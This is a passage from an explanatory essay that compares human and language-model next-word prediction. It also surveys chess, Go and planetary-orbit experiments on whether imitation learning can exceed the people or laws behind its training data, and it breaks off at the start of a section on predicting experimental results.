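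Models also improve unevenly. In Scheibner and colleagues' own model, the loss at short context quickly approached its final value during training, while the loss at long context fell much more slowly. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 models trained with matched amounts of computation and found that larger models became more even across academic subjects, while the gaps between regional dialects of English changed with the size of the population that speaks them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the losses on individual tokens contain information about a model's later performance that the average loss does not.

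## People and models compared at guessing the next word

If human ability can't get below some loss, an obvious way to look for that limit is to estimate the loss of people predicting text. Researchers have done this in several ways.

### The guessing game

Shlegeris and colleagues published the most direct comparison in 2022 and revised it for a journal in 2024. Their website shows a passage of web text one token at a time. Players guess the next token, see the right one, and guess again. Sixty people played for 30 dollars an hour. Some were staff or advisers at the researchers' lab, and the others were members of a Facebook group. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3, the largest model in the comparison, was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, beat every player.

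Accuracy counts only the top guess, whereas loss depends on the probability given to the right token, and nobody can write down 50,000 probabilities for every token they read. Following a suggestion by Paul Christiano, the researchers ran a separate experiment that asked for ratios instead. If $h(x)$ is the probability a person gives to token $x$, the probability of the right token $y$ is

$$h(y)=\left(\sum_{x}\frac{h(x)}{h(y)}\right)^{-1},$$

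because all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a reader of "The kettle began to" thinks "boil" half as likely as "whistle" and "sing" a tenth as likely, and rules out everything else. The reader's probability for "whistle" is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.625. The full sum would take about 50,000 comparisons, but most tokens are so unlikely that they add almost nothing. The researchers therefore drew a handful of alternatives from GPT-2-small, a model with 117 million parameters, and corrected the sum for how often it would propose each one.

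In each round, a player read up to 120 tokens of a web page and saw two candidates for the next token, the real one and one from GPT-2-small. The player then estimated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%. Fifty-four people took part, and the analysis used 1,640 comparisons covering 120 tokens of real text.

Players knew that the wrong candidate came from a language model, which could distort their answers. Someone who believed that GPT-2-small predicted perfectly would have no way to tell the candidates apart and would answer 50% every time. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the reward by the probability that GPT-2-small had given to the correct candidate. A player's best answer is then $h(x)/(h(x)+h(y))$, regardless of what the player thinks of the model.

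The estimated human perplexity was higher than the GPT-2 models' perplexity. The researchers treat this as reasonable evidence that human perplexity is high, but say they have no good way to measure it precisely. Their method tends to underestimate the loss, because a few samples often miss the alternatives that players overrate most. When they tested the method on language models with known loss, it was off by as much as half a bit.

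Overconfidence has the opposite effect, raising the players' estimated loss. Suppose players make ten comparisons for one token, GPT-2-small rates all the candidates as equally likely, and players answer 50% nine times. If they give the wrong candidate 90% in the tenth comparison, their estimated loss on that token is 0.85 bits higher than GPT-2-small's, and if they give it 99%, it is 3.4 bits higher. Some players also found the scoring hard to understand, and the calculation assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. The experiment is therefore good evidence of whether people or models did better, but it gives a poor estimate of the gap.

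### Earlier estimates of human perplexity

Before this experiment, people often quoted a human perplexity of about 12 per word, which is better than GPT-3's 20.5. The figure comes from a 2017 paper by Xiaoyu Shen and colleagues, and Steve Omohundro compared it with GPT-3's in a 2020 presentation. Shen's team asked people to rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human") and divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They plotted this score against perplexity for several language models, fitted a cubic curve and extended it to the score that human sentences received. Shlegeris and colleagues rejected the result mainly because the best model on the curve was a small pre-transformer model, so the human figure lay far outside the data. They also noted that the two perplexities came from different datasets, but thought this mattered less.

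The method in Shen's study estimates how low a model's perplexity would have to be before its sentences look human, much as Epoch AI's Direct Approach does for longer passages. Nobody in the study predicted words, so it could not have measured how well people do this, even with better models on the curve.

Studies in which people did predict words have given results close to those of the guessing game. Goldstein and colleagues found in 2022 that the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time on a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Cover and King's bettors had a loss of about 1.3 bits per character. At 4.79 characters per token, the average for OLMo 2 on web text, that would be a perplexity of about 75 per token. The conversion is rough because their alphabet had no punctuation or capital letters, but 75 is far above 12.

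### Were the people given a fair chance?

The players were beginners, because nobody has trained for years at guessing tokens, whereas we call a Go program superhuman when it beats people who have trained that long. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and were right 26% to 32% of the time, about as often as the other players. Five hours is very little practice, but much more might not close the gap with the models either. At about 36 seconds per guess, 10,000 hours of practice would cover a million tokens, while the models had read hundreds of billions.

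Players also had to guess tokens, which often aren't whole words. When the researchers kept only the 62% of tokens that are whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing awkward tokens and how much from removing rare proper names, which models predict better than people do. They concluded that with enough practice some people might beat GPT-2-small or GPT-Neo-1.3B, but even the best would be very unlikely to beat much larger models.

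A deliberate guess may also be a poor record of what a reader's brain expects. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, compared two estimates of how predictable a word is to readers. One comes from the cloze task, in which people continue an unfinished sentence and researchers count how many supply each word. The other is the probability GPT-2-small gives the word. Because people read expected words faster, Nair and Oh tested both estimates on six sets of reading times. On four, GPT-2-small's probabilities explained the times better, and adding the cloze answers did not improve the explanation. Neither estimate worked well on the other two.

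Readers seem to have finer expectations than a few dozen spoken or typed guesses reveal. With 40 to 90 answers per word, a cloze study can't distinguish a word with one chance in 200 from a word with one in 20,000, yet readers may treat them differently. Nair and Oh found that this low resolution explains part of GPT-2-small's advantage. They also say that new experiments are needed to establish whether human prediction is as fine-grained as the model's. If it is, the guessing game overstates human loss, but nobody can read the missing probabilities directly from a brain.

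Another reply, which Shlegeris and colleagues agree with, is that predicting text and writing it are different skills, so a low loss doesn't make a model as capable as people. A writer needs only one good continuation of "The kettle began to", while a predictor has to divide its probability correctly among all the good ones, and improves its score by learning features of the text that no reader would notice. People predicted worse than GPT-2 even though they wrote more coherently.

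### What reading times show about the difference

Since 2022, much of the evidence has come from psychologists who use language models to study reading. They use surprisal, the loss on a single word. In a standard analysis, they first predict reading times from simple properties such as a word's length and position, then add a model's surprisal and check how much the prediction improves.

In early studies, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite with 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read ten stories one word at a time, and eye movements from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model explained the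 reading times best, and each larger one did worse.

The misfit was greatest on proper names, other nouns and adjectives. On most of these words, the largest model's average surprisal was more than 2 bits below the smallest model's, equivalent to more than four times the probability. The gap between the two models was smaller over the whole text. People slow down at names, nouns and adjectives like these even though a large model predicts them well. After "Elvis", for instance, it gives "Presley" a high probability.

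How well a model's predictions fit human reading times depends on its amount of training as well as its size. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), by Oh and Schuler, examined eight Pythia models at many points in training. Most fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, when size made no consistent difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, each model fitted worse than the next smaller one. Very small models never learned enough for their fit to worsen in this way.

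Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced most of the disagreement between large models and human readers to rare words. They sorted the words in four collections of reading times, one from people reading an Agatha Christie novel, into five groups by frequency. The disagreement was strongest in the rarest fifth. Pythia models of all sizes learned to predict common words first and at about the same rate, and the larger models later became better than the smaller ones at predicting rare words.

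The researchers then let the models see only the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each rare word. Every model's surprisal rose as the context shrank, and rose more for larger models, which had used the distant text more. With only nine tokens, the larger models still predicted better than the smaller ones, so they had also learned stronger links between neighbouring words.

Memory for the text makes an even bigger difference when passages repeat. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) found that people and GPT-2 made similar predictions the first time a passage appeared but quickly diverged when it was repeated. The researchers traced the divergence to particular attention heads, the components that let a transformer use information from earlier tokens. When they made these heads favour recent tokens, GPT-2 behaved much more like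 a person.

In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2026), Oh and Linzen argue that language models now predict words so much better than readers do that they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute the models' advantage to two kinds of memory.

Language models have two memory advantages over people at guessing the next word. The first is long-term memory of the training text. A typical English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Someone reading "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" expects the name of a city, but has to know the fact to expect "Tupelo". The second is short-term memory of the text so far. A transformer can find a minor character's name from many pages earlier, while a reader of a long Russian novel may have forgotten who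 the character is.

Oh and Linzen call their evidence preliminary because most of the reading studies use ordinary texts and don't control what readers know or remember. A model's poor fit to reading times also doesn't by itself show that readers predict badly. Names, for example, may take longer to read because they bring many associations to mind, even when they are predictable. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that simple word frequency often helps to explain reading times even when the analysis already includes a language model's surprisal. Reading speed depends partly on recognising words, and rare words are harder to recognise even when their meaning is expected. The guessing experiments are therefore better evidence that models have a lower loss than people, while the reading studies are more useful for finding the words where models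 gain that advantage.

Larger Pythia models generally match people's guesses about the next word better, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, tested the models on 3,085 unfinished sentences, each completed by at least 100 people. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", people most often wrote "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" or "wasp". The 160-million-parameter model had "new" and "pest" among its top five, while the largest model's top five all had to do with bees and wasps.

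Still, the largest model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three quarters of people supplied. If the task were to predict the next person's answer, the model's loss on such a word would be 2 bits, compared with 0.42 for someone who knew the true share. Some of this gap may come from the setting, since the model was trained on web pages and nothing in its input shows that the sentence comes from a psychology test. But part of it is probably the ordinary excess loss $e$, from inferences that people make easily and the model doesn't. A model can therefore have a lower loss than people overall and still miss predictions that people find easy.

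### From human loss to the threshold loss

Most of the advantages in these studies come from memory, such as knowing where Elvis was born or recalling a name from 30 pages back. A model could have all of these advantages and still have a loss above the threshold, because the threshold doesn't restrict memory.

Results from small models suggest that the threshold lies far below human loss. Shlegeris and colleagues also measured the GPT-Neo family on The Pile, using both the models' training data and held-out text. The table shows the results, converted from perplexity to loss in nats per token. GPT-J is the largest of the three models.

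| Model | Parameters | Top guess correct, unseen text | Loss on unseen text | Loss on training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 125 million | 48% | 3.38 | 3.13 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 55% | 2.88 | 2.56 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 58% | 2.53 | 2.26 |

The losses on unseen text are quite uncertain, but loss falls by about the same amount from GPT-Neo-125M, the smallest model, to GPT-J in both columns (0.85 and 0.87 nats). GPT-Neo-125M already guessed more accurately than every player in the game, and nobody has shown that GPT-J makes inferences people couldn't. If GPT-J makes no such inferences, the threshold for this text is at or below its loss. If human loss is also no lower than GPT-Neo-125M's, the threshold is at least 0.85 nats below human loss. That is more than five times the 0.16 nats of excess loss that Besiroglu and colleagues' formula gives for Chinchilla, a much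 larger model.

By the same reasoning, if a model makes only inferences that people could make, its loss is an upper limit on the threshold. A lower loss gives a tighter limit but makes it harder to establish that the model does nothing people can't.

Someone could object that the real threshold is the loss of a person with unlimited time, a library and years of practice, not that of a volunteer on a website. Such a person would surely predict better. Looking things up would supply "Tupelo", turning back through the novel would recover the forgotten name, and practice would help with tokens and with giving sensible probabilities. These advantages address the weaknesses that the experiments identified, so this person's loss could be far lower.

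If people have literally unlimited time, though, the threshold disappears. GPT-2-small needs roughly one multiplication for each of its 117 million parameters to predict a token. A person with a printout of the parameters who did one multiplication every ten seconds would take about 37 years per token and would match GPT-2-small's loss exactly. With enough time, the same person could do the calculations of any larger model, or reverse a hash by trying every possible text. No computation would then be superhuman, and the lowest human loss would be the entropy floor.

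So the time allowed has to be finite. A day per token with a library is a reasonable choice, but the experiment would take a lot of work. Suppose the difference between the person's loss and a model's has a standard deviation of 1 nat across tokens. Measuring the average difference with a standard error of 0.03 nats would then take about 1,100 tokens, or three years of one person's work. Measuring a gap as small as the 0.00158 nats in the earlier invented example would take more than a million.

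Predicting the next word would be much easier for a person with access to a language model. They could copy GPT-J's probabilities and change them only where they noticed a mistake, such as a misread pronoun. Done well, this would give a lower loss than GPT-J's, with little effort on most tokens. But the person would be relying on the model's inferences. If we did the same with a much stronger model, we would need to know which of its predictions rest on inferences that people could have made, and we could not learn that from the combined loss.

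## Networks trained to predict chess moves, Go moves and planetary orbits

Chess and Go make it easier to compare a predictor with the people it predicts, because ratings measure each player's skill and a strong program can judge every move. With simulated planets, researchers know the exact law behind the data. They can train a network on game records or simulated orbits, measure how well it predicts, and then separately test how well it plays or how much of the law it has found.

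### Chess skill and the prediction of chess players

Lichess, a free chess website, publishes its users' games. In 2020 its players had an average rating of 1525, with 5% below 1000 and 10% above 2000. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, used these games to train Maia, a family of nine networks that predict a person's next move. Each network learned from 12 million games between players in one 100-point rating band, with bands from 1100 to 1900. The researchers tested every network on about 500,000 positions from each band. They excluded the first few moves of each game, which many players know by heart, and moves made with almost no time left.

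The comparison engines were Stockfish and Leela, whose strongest versions play far better than any person. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and scores the positions they lead to. Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned by playing against itself. The table shows which players each program predicted best and how often it chose the move the person made.

| Program | Rating of the players it predicted best | Moves predicted correctly |
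|---|---|---|
| Maia, trained on players rated 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |
| Leela, early and weak version | 1100 | 26.3% |
| Leela, strongest version tested | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Stockfish, deepest search tested | 1900 | 41.1% |

For players rated 1100 to 1900, every Maia network predicted moves better than every engine, so superhuman skill at chess is not enough for predicting people's moves. It does help somewhat, because people often find the good move. The deepest-searching versions of Stockfish predicted players of almost any strength, including weak ones, better than the weakened versions did. Searching ahead makes chess programs stronger, but when McIlroy-Young and colleagues let Maia explore possible continuations before choosing a move, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell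 by 5 to 10 percentage points.

Maia also predicted blunders better than Leela did, although both models predicted good moves more accurately than blunders. This is an example of Yudkowsky's point that a model gains by predicting human errors. A much stronger player can be worse at predicting how people go wrong.

*Maia-2* (2024) replaces Maia's separate networks with one unified model. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) models the thinking behind players' moves and reports a 25% improvement in prediction over Maia. If that result holds up, much of what Maia missed had to do with the players rather than with chess itself.

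These results are accuracies, not losses, and nobody knows the highest possible accuracy. Two players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and the same player might choose differently on another day.

### Estimating a player's strength from the moves

Each Maia network learned from players of about the same strength. A network that learns from players of mixed strength can lower its loss by estimating the strength of the two players in each game. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) tested whether a small language model does this. He trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million Lichess games written as text. The models predicted one character at a time and never received the rules of chess.

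The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so it wasn't reciting memorised games. Karvonen could identify what stood on each square of the board with 99.6% accuracy by applying a simple linear formula to the model's internal activations. A similar formula classified players as rated below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for an untrained network of the same design.

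The players didn't need to estimate their own strength, so this is another inference that the predictor makes and the author doesn't, like the belief states in small transformers. But an experienced chess teacher can also judge a player's strength from a few dozen moves, so the inference isn't superhuman.

Karvonen then changed the model's estimate of player skill. He averaged the model's internal numbers over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games between weak ones, and added the difference back while the model played Stockfish at its lowest level. In normal games, this raised the larger model's score only from 69.6% to 72.3%, while subtracting the difference cut the score to 11.9%. When each game began with 20 random moves, adding the difference had a much larger effect, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%.

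Karvonen's explanation is that after a senseless opening, the model predicts the moves of bad players. His formula classified 99.4% of such games as weak play. If he is right, the model could play better than its ordinary predictions showed. Similarly, Yudkowsky's actress can play an error-prone character without being error-prone herself.

But the model did not play better than the players whose games it was trained on. In an earlier test, the larger model scored 64% against Stockfish's lowest level, which plays at about 1300 Elo. That score corresponds to an advantage of about 100 points, so the model played at roughly 1400, below the average of 1690 in its training games.

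### The averaging effect

A network can also play better than the people it learned from. Most of the Maia networks in the table were best at predicting the moves of players rated 100 or 200 points above their training band, which suggests that the moves they predicted as most likely were slightly better than the typical moves in their training games.

Suppose a group of equally strong players each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among five other moves, playing each 8% of the time. A network that predicts them perfectly assigns the moves these same probabilities. If it plays by sampling from them, it is as strong as the players. If it always plays the most probable move, it finds the best move every time. It then outplays every one of them without calculating any further ahead than they do, since most of them would have found each of its moves.

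A network can play better than the people who produced its training data even when its loss is far from optimal. The lowest possible loss in this example is 1.32 nats per move. A poorer network that gives the best move a probability of only 30% and each of the others 14% has a loss of 1.51, but the move it gives the highest probability is still the best one in every position.

The effect depends on the errors being scattered. Suppose 64% of players find the best move in nine positions out of ten, but in the tenth only 24% find it and half make the same mistake. Each player still finds the best move 60% of the time on average, but the most popular move is wrong in one position out of ten. A network that learned only from these players would make that mistake every time, whereas 24% of the players would find the best move.

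Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, gives the version for questions with numerical answers. If people's answers to a question are $a_1,\dots,a_n$, with average $\bar a$, and the truth is $a$, then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-a)^2=(\bar a-a)^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-\bar a)^2.$$

The left side is the average of people's squared errors. The first term on the right is the squared error of their average answer, and the second measures how much they disagree. So whenever people disagree, the average answer has a lower squared error than they do on average, and the difference is exactly the amount of disagreement. Averaging does not remove any error they all share.

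Cunningham distinguishes four standards for calling a machine superhuman. It might beat the average person, the average of everyone's answers, the best single person overall, or, on each question, the person who answers it best. He thinks imitation can easily meet the first three by removing noise and pooling specialists' knowledge, because people mostly write about what they know. A model that predicts such text sounds like a hydrologist on water and an entomologist on insects, combining expertise that no one person has.

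Cunningham's fourth standard is the closest to superhuman computation. Averaging can't meet it, because some people would have played each favourite move. Cunningham argues that imitation could still meet it in other ways, for example if a model fills in gaps between different people's knowledge or starts from better assumptions about the world. He had found no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could.

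### How far averaging went in chess

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the effect by limiting the skill of the players in the training data. They trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, on Lichess games from 2023, with maximum player ratings of 1000, 1300 and 1500. The training data included only the moves and the result of each game, not the ratings. The researchers then rated each model from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

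They varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours the moves it rates most likely. At a temperature of 1, it draws moves with the probabilities it predicts. Other temperatures are usually applied by raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the temperature, and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.5, the 60% move in the example above would come up 92% of the time, and near zero the model almost always plays its most likely move.

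At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500. Players rated up to 1000 are roughly the weakest twentieth on Lichess, and the model trained on them played about as well as an average user. This is a large improvement, but it is well within the human range.

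Zhang and colleagues also proved that at a temperature of 1, a perfect predictor can't outperform the best player it learned from. The proof assumes that each position is equally likely to have come from any of the players, so the predictor's probabilities are the average of theirs. Its expected result is then the average of their expected results, which can't exceed the best player's. The assumption fails for a model like Karvonen's, which estimates a player's strength from earlier moves. Zhang and colleagues leave that case to future work.

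Changing the temperature doesn't change the network or its training loss, so the same model can play at two quite different strengths depending on how someone uses its predictions. The stronger version predicts human moves less well, because it puts nearly all its probability on one move and has a very large loss whenever a person chooses another.

The chess results are much less clear-cut than the example with 60% and five errors. In the games played by the weakest-trained model, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's favourite move was still usually not Stockfish's, although several moves are often nearly as good. Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, and much of the gain came from a few positions where it rose by more than 5. Zhang and colleagues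 conclude that averaging mainly removes occasional blunders at decisive moments.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to stronger players being less varied. In common positions, the moves of players rated up to 1500 varied less than those of players rated up to 1300 or 1000. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a careless player rated 2000. If so, better players see things that no number of weaker players see, so averaging the weaker players' moves wouldn't reveal them.

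The results could also reflect a limit on how well a network of this size can play from a written list of moves. All three models ended up at or below a rating of about 1500. Karvonen's larger model had the same number of parameters and played at about 1400 despite learning from stronger players, though ratings against different opponents aren't strictly comparable. Training a larger network on the 1500-rated data would help to tell the two explanations apart.

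Zhang and colleagues write that their work offers no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't, or that a low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning. They found a similar benefit outside chess, where several language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages better at lower temperatures.

### AlphaGo's network for predicting moves

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the European Go champion Fan Hui five games to none, began with a network that only predicted the moves of human experts. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained this 13-layer network on 30 million positions from the KGS Go Server, a website where people play Go. It predicted the expert's move in 57.0% of positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups at the time.

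Silver and colleagues built networks of several widths and saved copies during training, with accuracies between about 50% and 59%. They put each one into AlphaGo and had it play the match version of the program. Small improvements in accuracy led to large improvements in playing strength. This measures how much a better predictor helps a program that also searches ahead, not how well the predictor plays alone. Still, it directly measures a gain that the average loss tends to hide. If a few positions decide a game, a network that improves only on those positions will win many more games while its accuracy hardly changes.

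The network's strength can be roughly estimated from games played by an improved copy of it. Silver and colleagues trained the copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself, rewarding wins instead of correct predictions. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original, a gap of at least 240 rating points. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program ranked 2 dan among amateurs on KGS, which puts it about 300 points above Pachi. So the original was probably no more than about 60 points above Pachi, roughly the level of a good amateur. Ratings inferred through a third player can mislead, but this estimate gives no reason to think that the predictor had surpassed the experts it learned from.

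In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares treat AlphaGo as direct evidence on this question, because it learned extensively from human games and then played better than the best humans. The example is weaker evidence about prediction than it looks, because AlphaGo's strength also came from self-play, from a second network that estimates who is winning, and from searching ahead. When Silver and colleagues trained the second network on human games, it memorised their outcomes, so they generated 30 million new games by self-play instead. Systems like this show that a program can surpass the people it learned from if it also learns from winning, but a base model only learns to predict.

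Still, AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated experts than with a stronger copy trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose among a varied set of promising moves, whereas the copy had learned to concentrate on a single best one.

### Could a move predictor reach superhuman chess?

In a debate under Yudkowsky's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called titotal imagined an advanced GPT trained on every human chess game, excluding games played by computers or cheaters. It would use its capacity to model the psychology of someone like Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, at the top of his form. That would take a brilliant understanding of chess, titotal thought, but Stockfish would still easily beat it because Stockfish is designed to win.

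Tom Shlomi, who also gave the example of logic circuits with their outputs listed first, agreed that if a record follows the order in which things happened, a predictor won't do better than the process that produced it. But texts often state the outcome first. If a model learns from games whose winner appears before the moves, someone can begin a new game with "This is a game which white wins" and let the model continue. Shlomi claimed that a good enough predictor would then play superhuman chess.

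Bayes' rule shows how much this heading can do. If $h$ is the game so far, $m$ a possible move and $W$ the event that white wins, a perfect predictor that has read the heading uses

$$P(m\mid h,W)=P(m\mid h)\,\frac{P(W\mid h,m)}{P(W\mid h)}.$$

Suppose that 60% of players choose a natural move after which White wins half the time, and 1% choose a brilliant one after which White wins 90% of the time. The other 39% choose moves after which White wins 45% of the time. If the heading says that White won, the probability of the natural move rises to 62% and that of the brilliant move to 1.9%. A model that samples from these probabilities will rarely play the brilliant move, and one that always plays the most probable move will never play it.

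A person could find stronger moves with the same model by comparing its predictions with and without the heading. The brilliant move becomes nearly twice as likely when white is going to win, while the natural move hardly changes, so choosing the move with the largest ratio finds the brilliant one. But this only works if the model's probabilities for rare moves are accurate, and errors in those probabilities barely raise the loss. A model that uses the heading but still gives the brilliant move a 1% probability has an excess loss of only about 0.003 nats in this position. Shlomi's argument is therefore sound for a perfect predictor, but a predictor with a very small excess loss could still fail to play in the way he describes.

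Another weakness of the heading is that it makes the model predict games that white won against a human opponent, who presumably made mistakes. Against Stockfish, those predictions could lead white to play moves that rely on blunders its opponent won't make. Karvonen's adjustment to his model is the closest thing to a test of such a heading, because it also steers the model toward predicting better play. It helped only slightly in ordinary games.

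titotal replied that the loss function is a limitation once efficiency matters, since Stockfish already exceeds the best players by an enormous margin while GPT, given the same computation, still made illegal moves. That evidence dates from April 2023, and Karvonen's small model, which almost never makes an illegal move, has weakened it. But titotal also conceded that a future GPT might beat the best human by matching the patterns of winning games. What he doubted was that this would come near Stockfish.

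The evidence from chess mostly supports titotal. Zhang and colleagues trained only on games by players of average strength or below, so no result here concerns a model trained on the games of the strongest humans. Averaging over those games could plausibly produce a player somewhat better than any of the strongest humans, because even grandmasters blunder. Playing much better than that would require calculation that no player does, and such calculation barely lowers the loss on human games. If neither player can see that a move wins, the fact that it wins has little effect on whether someone plays it. The model would improve its predictions more by learning the players' strength, their habits and how they respond to time pressure.

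### Planets without Newton

A record of observations, such as Brahe's journal, is different because no person decides what happens next. Nobody has tested that thought experiment by training a language model on texts from before 1601, but in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner version with simulated planets.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. For each system they recorded a sequence of positions at intervals of either a week or six months, and rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next token in these sequences, which totaled about 20 billion tokens.

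On solar systems that the transformer had not seen, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it was. When it continued an orbit on its own for 100 steps, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller than the error from the same guess.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the transformer had found Newton's laws. Newton's law of gravitation says that the force between a planet and its star is proportional to

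$$\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The researchers gave the trained transformer a little further training, this time to output the force on each planet of our own solar system, with 1% of the true forces as examples. A network that already worked with something like Newton's laws should have needed very few examples. The forces it produced were poor.

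In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. From the transformer's outputs for five samples of solar systems, the program produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's and none physically sensible. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance at all. The same program recovered Newton's law in all five samples when it was applied to the outputs of a very simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities. The researchers conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb that work for different slices of the data, rather than one law.

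Vafa and colleagues also tested what the transformer generalises from. They made 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities, and trained a separate copy of the transformer on each. When extrapolating, the copies often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

The force tests call for caution because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in the main simulation. The planets there are so light that the star barely moves, and they don't affect each other. The transformer therefore couldn't have learned the masses by predicting positions, but the simple comparison method was given them. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system, and in the test on our own solar system they rescaled the forces so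 that the size of the planet's mass didn't matter. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal their masses. It failed in nearly the same way, with a formula in which the force falls off exponentially with distance.

### What the orbits imply for Brahe's journal

The experiment supports part of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. The AI in their example has to predict where Mars will be, and a network trained only on positions, with no textbook, learned to predict them extremely well for planets it had never encountered. If the network had been predicting Brahe's journal, it could have had a much lower loss than Brahe, and it would have made an inference that he couldn't make. That is superhuman computation as defined here, which doesn't require a compact law.

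The experiment contradicts the further idea that such an AI would end up with the insights of Kepler or Newton. The network reached a low loss on positions without gaining a general understanding of force. Predicting a single planet's path doesn't require Newton's law, since astronomers can extend an ellipse without knowing why planets follow one, and Vafa and colleagues compare the network's skill to Kepler's. They tested for Newton's mechanics but not for Kepler's ellipses, so it's unclear whether the network found something equivalent to the ellipses. They also rounded positions to steps of about 2 million kilometres, so once an approximation is accurate to well within one step, an exact law can hardly lower the loss any further.

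The transformer also had much better data than Brahe's journal would provide. It trained on perfect measurements of millions of simulated solar systems and had nothing else to learn, while an AI that had read everything up to 1601 would have noisy measurements of a few planets among a vast amount of unrelated text. But that AI would also have read Ptolemy, Copernicus and a good deal of geometry. A network that can combine such ideas might find a law with much less data, so the failure of a network trained only on coordinates doesn't rule this out.

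Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern with Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. They trained several kinds of network on the moves of 20 million games, and nearly all of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. When they trained one network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal as on the real one. The network had kept the distinctions that affect the next move and lost some of the others. Networks trained on the games were still considerably better than untrained ones at new questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs, but what they learned seems to have depended on what helped them predict the next move.

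Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions from each of five simulated solar systems, with the true force for 10 of them, and asked the models to predict the force for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had certainly read Newton's law, but the instructions didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the test mainly shows that the models didn't recognise the law in the data. The test was also small, and much stronger models have appeared since 2025.

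The form of the prompt may matter as much as the model. Cunningham imagines a model trained on a large set of astronomical records that contain a regularity no astronomer has noticed. If asked "where will Venus be on June the 16th?", the model should answer as an astronomer of the period would, mistakes included. If given the start of a logbook entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it should continue with its best prediction of what was actually seen, so only this prompt would draw on the regularity the astronomers missed.

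## What current language models can infer and compute while predicting

A prompt like Cunningham's logbook entry makes a model predict an observation without asking it a question. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on real science in much the same way. Many of the models were base models, so the results are direct evidence of what next-token prediction teaches. Most other recent evidence comes from models with further training, which can add abilities, such as skill at maths problems, and weaken some that prediction taught. This makes it harder to tell from these models what prediction alone can do.

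### Predicting the results of experiments

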